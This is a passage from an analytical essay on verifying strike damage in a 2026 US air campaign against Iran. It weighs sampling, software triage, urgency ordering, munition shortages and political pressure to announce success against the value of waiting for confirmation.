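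Checking a random sample cuts the workload the most, but it is mainly useful for estimating the failure rate. Suppose staff check 50 of a day's 340 strikes and find ten failures. The failure rate is then probably between 10 and 30 percent, which helps in judging a weapon, a unit or an agent that writes the reports. But the other 290 strikes would include about 58 failures, and nobody would know which they were. A pilot who has to fly past one particular radar therefore can't rely on a sample.

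Automated sorting can greatly shorten waits when analysts are working near capacity. If 39 strikes arrive each hour and analysts can clear 40, having software settle 10 of the 39 would cut the average time to confirm a strike from an hour to five and a half minutes. Adding enough analysts to clear 50 an hour would have the same effect. But it is hard to find ten strikes an hour that software can settle safely, because classifiers often miss damage to a single building.

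Software can also put urgent cases first without deciding any of them. Suppose one strike in ten is urgent, and analysts take urgent cases next but finish whatever they are working on. With 39 strikes an hour, an urgent assessment takes about three minutes on average, and the others take 66 minutes instead of 60. The added delay is small compared with the time saved on urgent cases, and a sorting mistake only delays an assessment. The urgent label should come from the list of missions that depend on the strike, because units that can mark their own strikes urgent will soon do so for most of them.

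### Speed and waiting

The argument for speed is strongest when the enemy can act before the assessment is finished. According to the inspector general's report quoted by JNS, Iran used concealment, deception and mobile launchers to protect its forces. A launcher that survives the first weapon may fire within the hour, possibly at the base the aircraft came from. Waiting for proof would put friendly troops and nearby civilians at risk, and firing a second weapon immediately may save more lives than it endangers. Late confirmation may also be useless, for instance if the enemy has already repaired the runway.

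Weapon shortages are a reason to wait for confirmation. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives the Pentagon's estimate that the munitions used by late June cost $22.3 billion, two-thirds of the operation's $33.4 billion total. JNS quotes the report's finding of "strategic inventory shortfalls". When weapons are scarce, fewer are justified per target, so checking the result of one shot before firing another makes sense for more targets. If all 13,500 targets had called for two weapons, each with a 0.7 chance of success, checking after the first could have saved up to 9,450 weapons. The real saving would have been much smaller, because many targets could move and some weapons have a better than 0.7 chance of success.

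Waiting also gives staff some protection from pressure to announce success. Just Security traces this pressure from inflated body counts in Vietnam to complaints by analysts that CENTCOM had pushed them to present the campaign against Islamic State too favorably. An analyst needs unusual confidence to contradict a result that a president has already announced. After US strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, President Trump repeatedly said they had "obliterated" the nuclear program. According to The Washington Times (2026), the strikes were widely thought to have set the program back by at least a year without destroying it.

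Speed and waiting conflict less than these arguments suggest, because a force can keep striking other targets while assessors work. The wait matters only if a decision depends on the assessment, such as whether to strike again or send the transports. Staff could record those decisions before each strike, assign an overhead sensor to the strikes they depend on, and assess those strikes first. The other assessments could take a day. A high strike rate is then a reason to prioritize assessments rather than skip them. Deconfliction measures should still stay in place by default until the effects are confirmed.

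Waiting longer will not always confirm a strike's effects. The Cipher Brief's *Half Measures and Maximum Risk in Iran* argues that remote surveillance cannot determine whether strikes destroyed underground nuclear facilities or whether mobile launchers survived, and that inspectors would have to enter the tunnels and warehouses. More satellite images would add little. Under the gate, staff would mark such targets UNKNOWN and should plan as if they still work.
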